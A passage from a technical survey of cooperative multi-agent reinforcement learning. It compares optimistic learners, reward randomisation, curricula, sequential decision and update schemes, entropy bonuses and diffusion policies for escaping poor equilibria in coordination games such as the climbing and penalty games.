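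In the 21 no-conflict games with two agents and two actions each, Pareto Actor-Critic reached the best equilibrium in all five runs of every game. Ordinary methods were unreliable in three of these games, all similar to the stag hunt. The other 18 provide little evidence about the remedy, since 15 of them have only one equilibrium.

Pareto Actor-Critic also solved the climbing game with two and three agents and the penalty game at k = −100. In the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues, MAPPO had settled on the middle action in that penalty game. Here it reached a best joint action too, so the climbing games are better evidence that the modified gradient helped.

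In level-based foraging, where the baselines had struggled, Pareto Actor-Critic earned close to the maximum of 1 with both two and three agents.

The maximum causes overestimation when play continues over many steps, because it selects the critic's largest overestimates. Christianos and colleagues reduced this by using the rewards agents actually received for the first N steps of each estimate and the optimistic value only after that. The foraging agents overestimated their returns and earned much less with N = 1, but solved the task with N = 2, 5 or 10. However, a very large N makes the critic learn the ordinary value of the agents' current behaviour instead of the optimistic value.

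### MaxMax Q-learning and later methods

Pareto Actor-Critic needs to know what the partners did during training. MaxMax Q-learning, from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, does without this information. Each agent learns the range of next states that can follow its own action, a range that exists largely because partners behave differently from one occasion to the next. The agent then samples possible next states from that range and updates towards the best one:

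Q(s, a) ← max over s′ of [R(s, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is a possible next state and γ discounts later rewards. The outer maximum reflects the assumption that partners will be helpful, and the inner one reflects the assumption that the agent itself will act well.

In one test, two agents had to enter a target area together and were penalized if only one was inside. The table shows average returns over eight runs for two penalties. DDPG is the single-agent form of MADDPG.

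| Method | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMax Q-learning | −15.7 | −18.0 |
| Hysteretic DDPG | −19.1 | −50.1 |
| Independent DDPG | −30.9 | −60.3 |

The two settings differed only in the penalty, so the results are good evidence that MaxMax Q-learning reduces the penalty's effect. The method's theory assumes deterministic transitions. If the environment is random, the best next state may result from luck rather than from anything a partner could do.

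Two papers from 2025 take other approaches to optimism. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls most earlier methods heuristic and derives optimistic values from convex risk measures, a standard way of weighting good and bad outcomes differently. In *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, separate networks learn optimistic values that never decrease, and agents use these values only to choose which actions to explore. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of actions each agent has. The paper reports occasional instability early in training and leaves the extension to policy gradients open.

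### Lucky rewards

An optimistic learner can't easily tell whether its partner or chance caused a bad outcome. In a standard variant of the climbing game, (a1, b1) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. Distributed Q-learning keeps the 14 as its estimate and ranks this joint action above the one that always gives 11. In a second variant, every joint action has a random reward with the same average as before. Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game and measured how often it found the best joint action.

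| Method | Fixed rewards | Only (a1, b1) random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Lenient learning | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Lenient learning does best because it eventually averages rewards. By then, ideally, both agents have mostly stopped playing at random, so the average reflects the randomness in the rewards more than the partner's mistakes. But the right amount of leniency, L, depends on the game. Wei and Luke set L to ten million for fixed rewards, 1,000 for the first variant and 10 for the second. Someone facing a new task wouldn't know in advance which value to use.

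For hysteretic learning, the balance calculation gives a narrow range of suitable rates. When only (a1, b1) has a random reward, both agents prefer their part of the best joint action against a random partner if α is between 7 and about 14 times β. A smaller ratio gives too much weight to the penalties, and a larger one gives too much weight to the chance reward of 14. Wei and Luke used a ratio of 10.

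Clipped advantages have the same weakness, even for an agent with no partners. Suppose the agent chooses between a sure reward of 11 and a coin toss that pays 14 or 0. Under exact clipped updates, it ends up taking the sure reward only a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is then 8, so the sure reward has an advantage of 3. The coin toss has an advantage of 6 half the time and a negative advantage, clipped to zero, the other half. Learning stops there because the clipped advantages of both choices average 3.

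Scaling negative advantages by c, instead of removing them, fixes this example if c is above 3/11 (about 27%). Larger gambles would need a larger c, which brings back more of the penalty for failed coordination. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards can mislead their method and leave tests of partial scaling in such games to future work.

Palmer and colleagues found that the problem persists with neural networks. They turned the climbing game into a task for two firefighters, who each choose one of three pieces of equipment before meeting at a fire. Lenient networks struggled when the agents chose their equipment out of each other's sight and all rewards were random. If they began averaging rewards too early, the penalties lowered their estimates, and if they began too late, they kept favoring actions that had earned high rewards by chance.

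Palmer and colleagues responded by estimating, for each choice of equipment, the lowest reward that a well-coordinated team would receive. Their agents discard any episode whose reward falls below this estimate and average the rest. They mostly reached the best joint policy, even with random rewards. The method requires penalties for failed coordination to be lower than any reward a coordinated team could receive. It also requires identifying which choice each episode represents, which is easy with three pieces of equipment but much harder in most tasks.

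### Equally good equilibria

An optimistic agent has no reason to prefer one best joint action over another. Claus and Boutilier tested this in 1998 with joint action learners in the penalty game at k = −10. Their purely optimistic explorers valued each action by its best possible outcome, so they valued both outer actions at 10 regardless of what the partner was doing. If both agents choose between those two actions at random, they earn 10 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of 0. Claus and Boutilier report that this strategy "fares poorly".

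They also tried two strategies that took the partner into account. One multiplied the best outcome of an action by the estimated probability that the partner would play the matching action. The other gave equal weight to the best outcome and the ordinary expected value. Both reached a best joint action every time, but the equal mixture received more reward during learning.

Distributed Q-learning solves the same problem by adding a rule that an agent changes its preferred action only when another has a strictly higher value. The first time the agents play (a0, b0), both receive a reward of 10, and each adopts its part of that joint action. Finding (a2, b2) later doesn't change their preferences, because its reward is no higher. This works only if all the agents follow the rule. Lenient learners have no such rule and rely on chance to break the tie. Chance always broke it in Wei and Luke's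 tests, but in one very lenient run the agents needed about 6,500 plays.

With clipped advantages, an agent's update still depends partly on what its partner does. An outer action has a positive advantage only when the partner plays the matching action, so if one agent slightly favors an outer action, the other can come to favor the matching one.

The exact update of Pareto Actor-Critic lacks this feedback because it values an outer action at 10 whatever the partner does. A greedy Q-learning version of the same idea sometimes ended in the cells worth −100, but Pareto Actor-Critic coordinated in all five of its runs. If each agent had picked an outer action at random, all five runs would have coordinated only one time in 32. Christianos and colleagues credit the learned policy, but the idealised update does not explain how the agents broke the tie.

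### The cost of joint values

Pareto Actor-Critic has to compare all the combined actions of an agent's partners to find their best response. An agent with nine partners, each with five actions, has 1,953,125 combinations to check in every state. Christianos and colleagues kept the critic small by feeding it the partners' actions as inputs and evaluating many combinations in parallel, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

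Their more scalable version, PACDCG, uses a deep coordination graph as its critic, so it learns values only for individual actions and pairs of actions. It searches for the joint action with the highest total by passing messages along the graph. PACDCG solved the two-agent climbing game but settled on a worse equilibrium with three agents. It earned about 0.6 in three-agent foraging and only slightly more than zero in boulder pushing.

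In the earlier game, three agents earn 10 if all act, and otherwise lose p for each agent that acts. No sum of individual and pairwise values fits these rewards exactly. If the critic learns from uniformly random play, its best fit overestimates the reward when nobody acts by (10 + 3p)/8 and underestimates the reward when everyone acts by the same amount. Once p exceeds 10, the critic ranks doing nothing above the best joint action, and an optimistic agent that relies on it will stop acting.

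Christianos and colleagues also ran PACDCG on two StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents, more than the full algorithm could handle. The results show that the approximation is computationally feasible with that many agents. Whether it still finds risky joint actions remains untested there, because the tasks don't have large penalties for failed coordination and other algorithms solve them too.

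## Tests of changed rewards, ordered decisions and added randomness

Optimistic methods change how an agent learns from failed attempts at coordination. Other remedies change the rewards during training, the order in which agents choose or update, or the amount of randomness in their policies. The agents still face the original task at the end, so a remedy that works is evidence of what kept ordinary policy gradients from the best joint action.

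### Training on random rewards

In reward randomisation, Tang and colleagues change the game's rewards but not the learning algorithm. They draw N sets of rewards at random, train a separate team on each with ordinary policy gradient, and score every team on the original game. The best team can then continue training on the original rewards, which they call fine-tuning.

In the stag hunt, each of N teams trains with all four payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and both hunters start with random policies. At least one team provably learns to hunt the stag together with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6^N. The original payoffs do not affect this probability, because the teams never train on them. Plain policy gradient, restarted on the original game, needs at least on the order of 1/ε attempts to learn the same behavior, where ε shrinks as the penalty for hunting alone grows.

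A short calculation gives the exact chance for one random game. A hunter's gradient depends on a − b, the gain from choosing stag when the partner also chooses stag, and on c − d, the gain from choosing stag when the partner chooses hare. Each difference is positive half the time, so the four combinations of signs are equally likely.

| a − b | c − d | Where the hunters end | Chance that both choose stag |
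|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | both at stag | 100% |
| positive | negative | both at stag or both at hare | 50% |
| negative | positive | one at each | 0% |
| negative | negative | both at hare | 0% |

The hunters' average chance of success in a random game is 37.5% if they take small steps of equal size, slightly below the 40% that the theorem implies. The difference hardly matters, because ten random games give a 99% chance of success with either figure. On the original game at c = −20, the hunters would need about 1,100 restarts to reach the same chance.

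The method works because hunting the stag together is already a stable end point of the original game. The hunters only need a starting policy from which the gradient leads to it.

Random rewards help much less when they can vary in many ways. If all nine rewards of the climbing game were drawn independently, no joint action would have an advantage, so a team would end at (a0, b0) one time in nine. For ten agents with three actions each, the chance would be one in 59,049.

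Tang and colleagues therefore vary only a few reward weights in larger games. In Monster-Hunt, with no reward for apples and no penalty for meeting the monster alone, the agents learned to walk to a corner together and wait for the monster. After fine-tuning on the original rewards, they learned the best strategy, which is to approach the monster together. In Escalation, removing the penalty was enough. The extra training runs don't explain the Monster-Hunt result, because training the same number of teams on the original rewards had failed.

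The success in Agar.io is harder to interpret because the changed reward removed a conflict of interest as well as a risk. In the aggressive setting, the best team before fine-tuning had trained with no reward for eating its partner. Fine-tuning restored that reward and raised the team's score from 6.0 to 8.9. The players kept cooperating, and even took turns letting each other eat part of their mass.

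### Starting without the penalty

Shi and colleagues change only the penalty. Their curriculum, CURO, first trains agents on a version of the task with a small penalty or none, then moves them to the full penalty. If the agents still fail, CURO uses an intermediate penalty.

The climbing game shows how temporarily removing penalties can work. If both −30 rewards are replaced with 0 and the agents start from uniform play, a0 and a2 are equally good for A on average, and B at first prefers b1. But B soon drops b2, which makes a2 less valuable to A. A also drops a1, which makes b1 less valuable to B. Exact gradients then lead the agents to (a0, b0). When the −30s return, the agents stay there if each already plays its action in that pair more than about 77% of the time. If the penalties return too early, the gradient can lead them away.

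QMIX solved even the 16-agent hunting game when the first stage of training had no penalty. It had failed at that game when it trained with the full penalty from the start. Shi and colleagues count the first stage as part of the training time, so longer training does not explain the success.

In the robot tasks, the first stage used the ordinary penalty for moving backward. On the task that multiplied this penalty by 100, HATRPO also trained in an intermediate stage that multiplied it by 30. HATRPO gained on all four tasks, but HAPPO gained nothing on one six-agent running robot.

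CURO's exploration schedule and stored experience may also contribute. QMIX's agents choose all their actions at random at first, but only 5% of them after 400,000 steps. CURO doesn't restart this schedule when it introduces the penalty, so each agent's partners are already fairly predictable by then. CURO also carries over stored experience from the first stage, which contains many successful catches. Without that experience, the agents did worse in both hunting games. Algorithms such as HAPPO learn only from fresh data, so they can carry over only the policy and critic.

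The StarCraft results suggest that agents adapt to the penalty after it appears. On three maps, teams trained with CURO lost fewer units than QMIX teams that had trained without a penalty for losses, and on a fourth they took less damage. But the curriculum requires a separate penalty term that the designer can reduce. In a game like Wei and Luke's example, where agents fail to settle on the best joint action even though no reward is negative, the designer would have to decide which other rewards to change.

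### Choosing in turn during training

Ye and colleagues keep the rewards unchanged and have agents choose one after another during training, each seeing the earlier choices. The environment moves on only after the last agent has chosen. A learning algorithm can therefore treat the agents as a single agent that makes several small decisions at each step. A second stage, called distillation, then trains separate policies to imitate the learned behavior so that the agents can act at the same time.

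If A chooses first in the game with rewards of 10, 5 and 1 on the diagonal and −30 everywhere else, B has separate probabilities for its reply to each of A's actions. B learns to answer a0 with b0, a1 with b1 and a2 with b2. A's three actions are then worth 10, 5 and 1, so A learns to play a0.

The agents can also escape from (a1, b1). If B almost always plays b1 at first, a0 is worth about −30 to A. But each time A tries a0, B's reply to a0 improves, while its reply to a1 stays the same. Once B answers a0 with b0 more than seven times in eight, a0 is worth more than 5 and A begins to switch. This can take a very long time if A rarely tries a0. Agents that choose at the same time can't escape this way, because B has only one set of probabilities for all of A's actions.

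Ye and colleagues prove that if a single-agent algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy, the two-stage method built on it has the same guarantee for a team. The theorem requires every agent to observe the full state, which lets each agent work out what the others will choose even though it no longer sees their choices. Under partial observation, an earlier choice may depend on something that a later agent can't see.

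Distillation can also fail when several joint actions are equally good. In the penalty game, A may learn to play a0 and a2 half the time each while B always matches it, which earns 10. If each agent then copies only how often it took each action, the agents miscoordinate half the time. The agents have to settle on one of the good joint actions before distillation. The theorem allows for this, but the imitation loss used in the experiments does not ensure it.

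The practical algorithm, TAD-PPO, uses PPO for the first stage. Ye and colleagues tested it on a set of ten one-step games, where it reached the best total reward and none of six other algorithms, including MAPPO and HAPPO, solved all ten. They also examined one well-known matrix closely:

| | a0 | a1 | a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **b1** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **b2** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

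Against a partner that acts at random, action a0 gets an average reward of −5.3, and each of the other actions gets −4. MAPPO settled on a mixture of the four joint actions with a reward of 0, while TAD-PPO always chose the joint action with a reward of 8.

TAD-PPO beat MAPPO on four and HAPPO on five of the six StarCraft maps that Ye and colleagues discuss in detail. They designed one of these maps to trap the team in a suboptimal strategy. The team can avoid an enemy's explosion only if all three of its units shoot that enemy instead of a nearer one, and a unit that switches targets alone just slows the attack on the nearer one. MAPPO kept attacking the nearer enemy, while TAD-PPO learned to switch targets after 4 million steps. In simulated football, TAD-PPO beat MAPPO in the hardest of three scenarios. HAPPO matched TAD-PPO in one and failed in the other two.

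These comparisons used three seeds. TAD-PPO also has an attention module for reading earlier choices, and HAPPO's agents don't share parameters, so the methods differed in more than the order of choices. Comparing the two stages is more informative. The separate policies did about as well as the agents that still saw earlier choices. Separate policies could therefore carry out the good behaviour, even where training them directly with MAPPO had not produced it.

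Having agents choose in turn does not reduce the number of combinations to learn about. With ten agents and three actions per agent, every state has 29,524 possible sequences of earlier choices, counting the empty one. TAD-PPO depends on a neural network to generalise across them.

### Updating in turn while acting together

HATRPO also puts the agents in an order, but only for updates. During play, all agents still choose at the same time.

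Having the agents update in turn can help when two joint actions are equally good, because the second agent can respond to the first agent's new preference. It doesn't help at (a1, b1) in the climbing game, because whichever agent updates first still gets a lower reward by switching alone.

HATRPO sets the same limit on how far each agent's policy may move in one update. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2026) presents two variants that instead limit the team's total policy change and allow larger changes for agents with more to gain. HATRPO-G picks agents one by one according to expected improvement per unit of policy change, and HATRPO-W uses a formula to divide the total among the agents.

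In a two-agent game with continuous actions, HATRPO stopped near a lower peak at about (2, 1), while both variants reached the higher peak near (5, 5). If the agents' policies keep the listed spread of 1.15, the expected reward is about 0.52 where HATRPO stopped and 0.83 at the higher peak. The expected reward falls by only about 0.001 on the way to the higher peak, so a slightly larger step is enough to escape the lower one. By comparison, the dip between (a1, b1) and (a0, b0) in the climbing game is more than 17 units deep.

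Shek and colleagues also used a matrix game in which agents can switch to the best joint action one at a time without lowering the reward. The variants HATRPO-G and HATRPO-W reached that action faster than HATRPO. The researchers report that, across the benchmarks, HATRPO-G improved final performance by 25.2% and HATRPO-W by 22.5%, though HATRPO-G's results varied more.

These gains show that dividing the allowance differently can speed up learning, but not that it overcomes a large penalty. The formula for HATRPO-W ranks agents by their average advantage under their current policies. That average is always zero when the estimates are exact, so the ranking must depend on estimation error or on details of the code that the formula omits.

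### Randomising over joint actions

A policy with more randomness tries more actions, but the effect on coordination depends on whether the randomness applies to joint actions or to each agent separately. In multi-agent soft Q-learning, Wei and colleagues apply it to joint actions. A centralised critic learns the value Q(a, b) of each joint action, and the target policy is

π(a, b) ∝ exp(Q(a, b)/α).

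The temperature α controls the randomness. A high temperature makes all joint actions almost equally likely, and a temperature near zero puts nearly all the probability on the best one. In the climbing game, the best joint action is the most likely at every temperature, with a probability of 97% at α = 1.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on the game with a broad peak of height 0 and a narrow peak of height 10, scaling rewards to a tenth of their original size. They trained for 150 epochs and lowered α from 1 to 0.001 over 15 epochs, starting at epoch 100. With exact values, about 30% of joint actions would fall in the narrow peak's region at α = 1, about three quarters at 0.3 and almost all at 0.1. The agents reached the narrow peak in 72% of 50 runs, while MADDPG never did.

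The result supports the explanation that local search caused MADDPG to fail, since soft Q-learning had the same kind of centralised critic but searched widely before settling. The other 28% of runs failed, which suggests that the schedule or the learned values were not reliable enough. Wei and colleagues planned to try other schedules.

Agents can also fail to coordinate when they act on a joint policy, because each draws a complete joint action from its own network and carries out only its own part. If two joint actions are equally good, the agents may draw different ones. *Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this "executed" relative overgeneralisation, though it is closer to what other authors call miscoordination. The paper uses "perceived" relative overgeneralisation for an agent that learns the wrong joint policy because it misjudges its partners.

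Their algorithm combines a temperature with an order of agents. During training, it starts from a set of possible joint actions and repeatedly adjusts each agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it, to move the set towards the target distribution above. Sheng and colleagues prove that repeating these adjustments leads to the optimal joint policy when the number of actions is finite, and that the agents can carry it out as α approaches zero. The practical version replaces the repeated adjustments with neural networks, so it only approximates the process in the proof.

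According to the longer 2023 version of *Negotiated Reasoning*, when the team acts, each agent also receives the random numbers drawn by the agents before it. Agents can use these numbers to choose the same joint action when several are good, but they need a way to exchange the numbers.

Sheng and colleagues compared the methods on a three-agent game with a low peak of 0 and a high peak of 10, and they varied the game by reducing the high peak's width, s. In a second task, Particle Gather, two particles have to reach a landmark at the same time, and two agents steer each particle. The table shows average returns.

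| Method | s = 3 | s = 2 | s = 1.5 | Particle Gather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated reasoning | 9.60 | 9.64 | 9.71 | 4.76 |
| Lenient deep learning | 9.54 | 1.63 | −0.07 | −0.75 |
| Multi-agent soft Q-learning | 8.92 | −0.58 | −0.34 | −0.54 |
| MADDPG | 2.08 | −0.66 | −0.64 | 0.00 |

Soft Q-learning worked only when the high peak was wide. A narrower peak fills less of the action space, so random joint actions land on it less often. Sheng and colleagues used the same temperature schedule for the other methods in most tests, so the schedule alone does not explain the advantage of negotiated reasoning. They did not separate the effect of the decision order from the effect of the shared random numbers.

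### Entropy bonuses for separate policies

The more common way to add randomness is to reward each agent for keeping its own policy random. The entropy of a policy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), is highest when all actions are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds ι times the agents' total entropy to the expected reward, where ι sets the strength of the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues use such a bonus to remove bad local optima. In their game with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, let p and q be the two agents' probabilities of playing a, the action in the better equilibrium. The expected reward is

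J = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

When p and q change together, J curves upwards with a second derivative of 6, so it has a peak at each end. Entropy curves downwards, with a second derivative of at most −8 for the two agents together. J plus ι times the entropy therefore has only one peak when ι is above 3/4.

The bad peak disappears even earlier, at about ι = 0.32. Once it is gone, the agents move from any starting point to the peak where both usually play a. At ι = 3/4, they play a 91% of the time and earn 1.66 on average. If the designer then removes the bonus, they reach the best reward of 2.

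The theorem from Zhang and colleagues extends this argument to networks of agents. If the bonus is strong enough and each action's probability stays above a fixed minimum, learning approaches the highest value of expected reward plus entropy, apart from errors caused by sampling, the critic and limited information about distant agents. The theorem does not guarantee the highest expected reward, and Zhang and colleagues say the bonus won't work everywhere.

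In the climbing game with ι = 20, the combined objective has a single peak, where A plays a2 45% of the time, B plays b2 41% of the time, and the team's average reward is about −1.6. If ι falls slowly to zero, the agents follow the peak to (a1, b1) and end with a reward of 7. The bonus removes the dependence on the starting policy, but the agents still miss the best joint action.

The same procedure can succeed in the penalty game with k = −100. As ι falls to about 25, a slight preference for one pair of outer actions begins to reinforce itself. The agents still play outer actions 46% of the time at that point, so they can settle on a joint action worth 10. Without the bonus, agents that start from uniform play would move to the middle action. These calculations assume exact gradients and that ι falls very slowly. The bonuses are also far stronger than usual. Shi and colleagues, for example,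 used entropy coefficients of 0 or 0.01 in their HAPPO runs, though on tasks with different reward scales.

An entropy bonus can even remove a good equilibrium. Christianos and colleagues argue that it keeps partners' play close to random, which makes the safe action more attractive. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two thirds of the time. Once the bonus's weight ι exceeds about 0.32, both players act too randomly to sustain stag hunting, and the only remaining equilibrium is one in which both usually choose the safe action.

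The stag hunt has the same threshold as the example from Zhang and colleagues because the two games have the same gradients with the actions swapped. In both, a strong bonus keeps the equilibrium whose action does better against a random partner. This is the better equilibrium in their example but the worse one in the stag hunt.

### Policies with several peaks

When actions are continuous, agents usually sample them from a Gaussian distribution, which has one peak. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Balim and Li, 2026) shows that this single peak can stop agents from exploring a good action. The paper studies an algorithm that multiplies an action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, averaged over the other agents' actions. Exact updates can produce a distribution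 with several peaks, which a Gaussian policy cannot represent.

In one example, each agent picks a number. The reward falls as the number moves away from 0, apart from small bumps near −0.5 and 0.5. A choice near −0.5 also has up to a 0.5% chance of leading to a reward of 20,000 on the next step. After discounting, that chance is worth about 10, so −0.5 is by far the best choice. But an agent that has not yet seen the large reward narrows its Gaussian policy around 0 and becomes less and less likely to find it.

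Under the paper's assumptions, one agent has at most a 45% chance of finding the large reward. A team reaches its goal only if all n agents succeed, so its chance is at most 0.45^n, which is 20% for two agents and 0.03% for ten.

This failure comes from individual agents failing to explore, rather than from relative overgeneralisation. Each agent's best action has the highest average value whatever its partners do, and the team receives no penalty if only some agents succeed. A larger team is more likely to include an agent that fails.

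The proposed remedy represents each policy with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps and can produce a distribution of actions with several peaks. In the researchers' tests, it improved performance on four sets of tasks, including simulated robots and a version of StarCraft. But its updates still use values averaged over partners' actions, so in the climbing game even exact updates starting from uniform play would make a0 less likely.

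### What each method requires

The table compares the practical requirements. "For the proof" means that the theory assumes every agent sees the full state, although the algorithm may run when agents see less.

| Method | Control of the reward | Central training | Full observation | Temperature or entropy setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward randomisation | yes | no | no | no |
| CURO | yes | depends on the algorithm | no | no |
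| Transformation and distillation | no | yes | for the proof | no |
| HATRPO and its variants | no | yes | for the proof | no |
| Multi-agent soft Q-learning | no | yes | no | schedule |
| Negotiated reasoning | no | yes | for the proof | schedule |
| Strong entropy bonus | no | no, but agents share information with neighbours | no | high strength |
| Diffusion policies | no | no | for the proof | no |

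Designers who train agents in a simulator can usually change the reward and often have access to all agents' actions, so they could try either a curriculum or having the agents choose in turn. None of the experiments above compares these two approaches on the same task.
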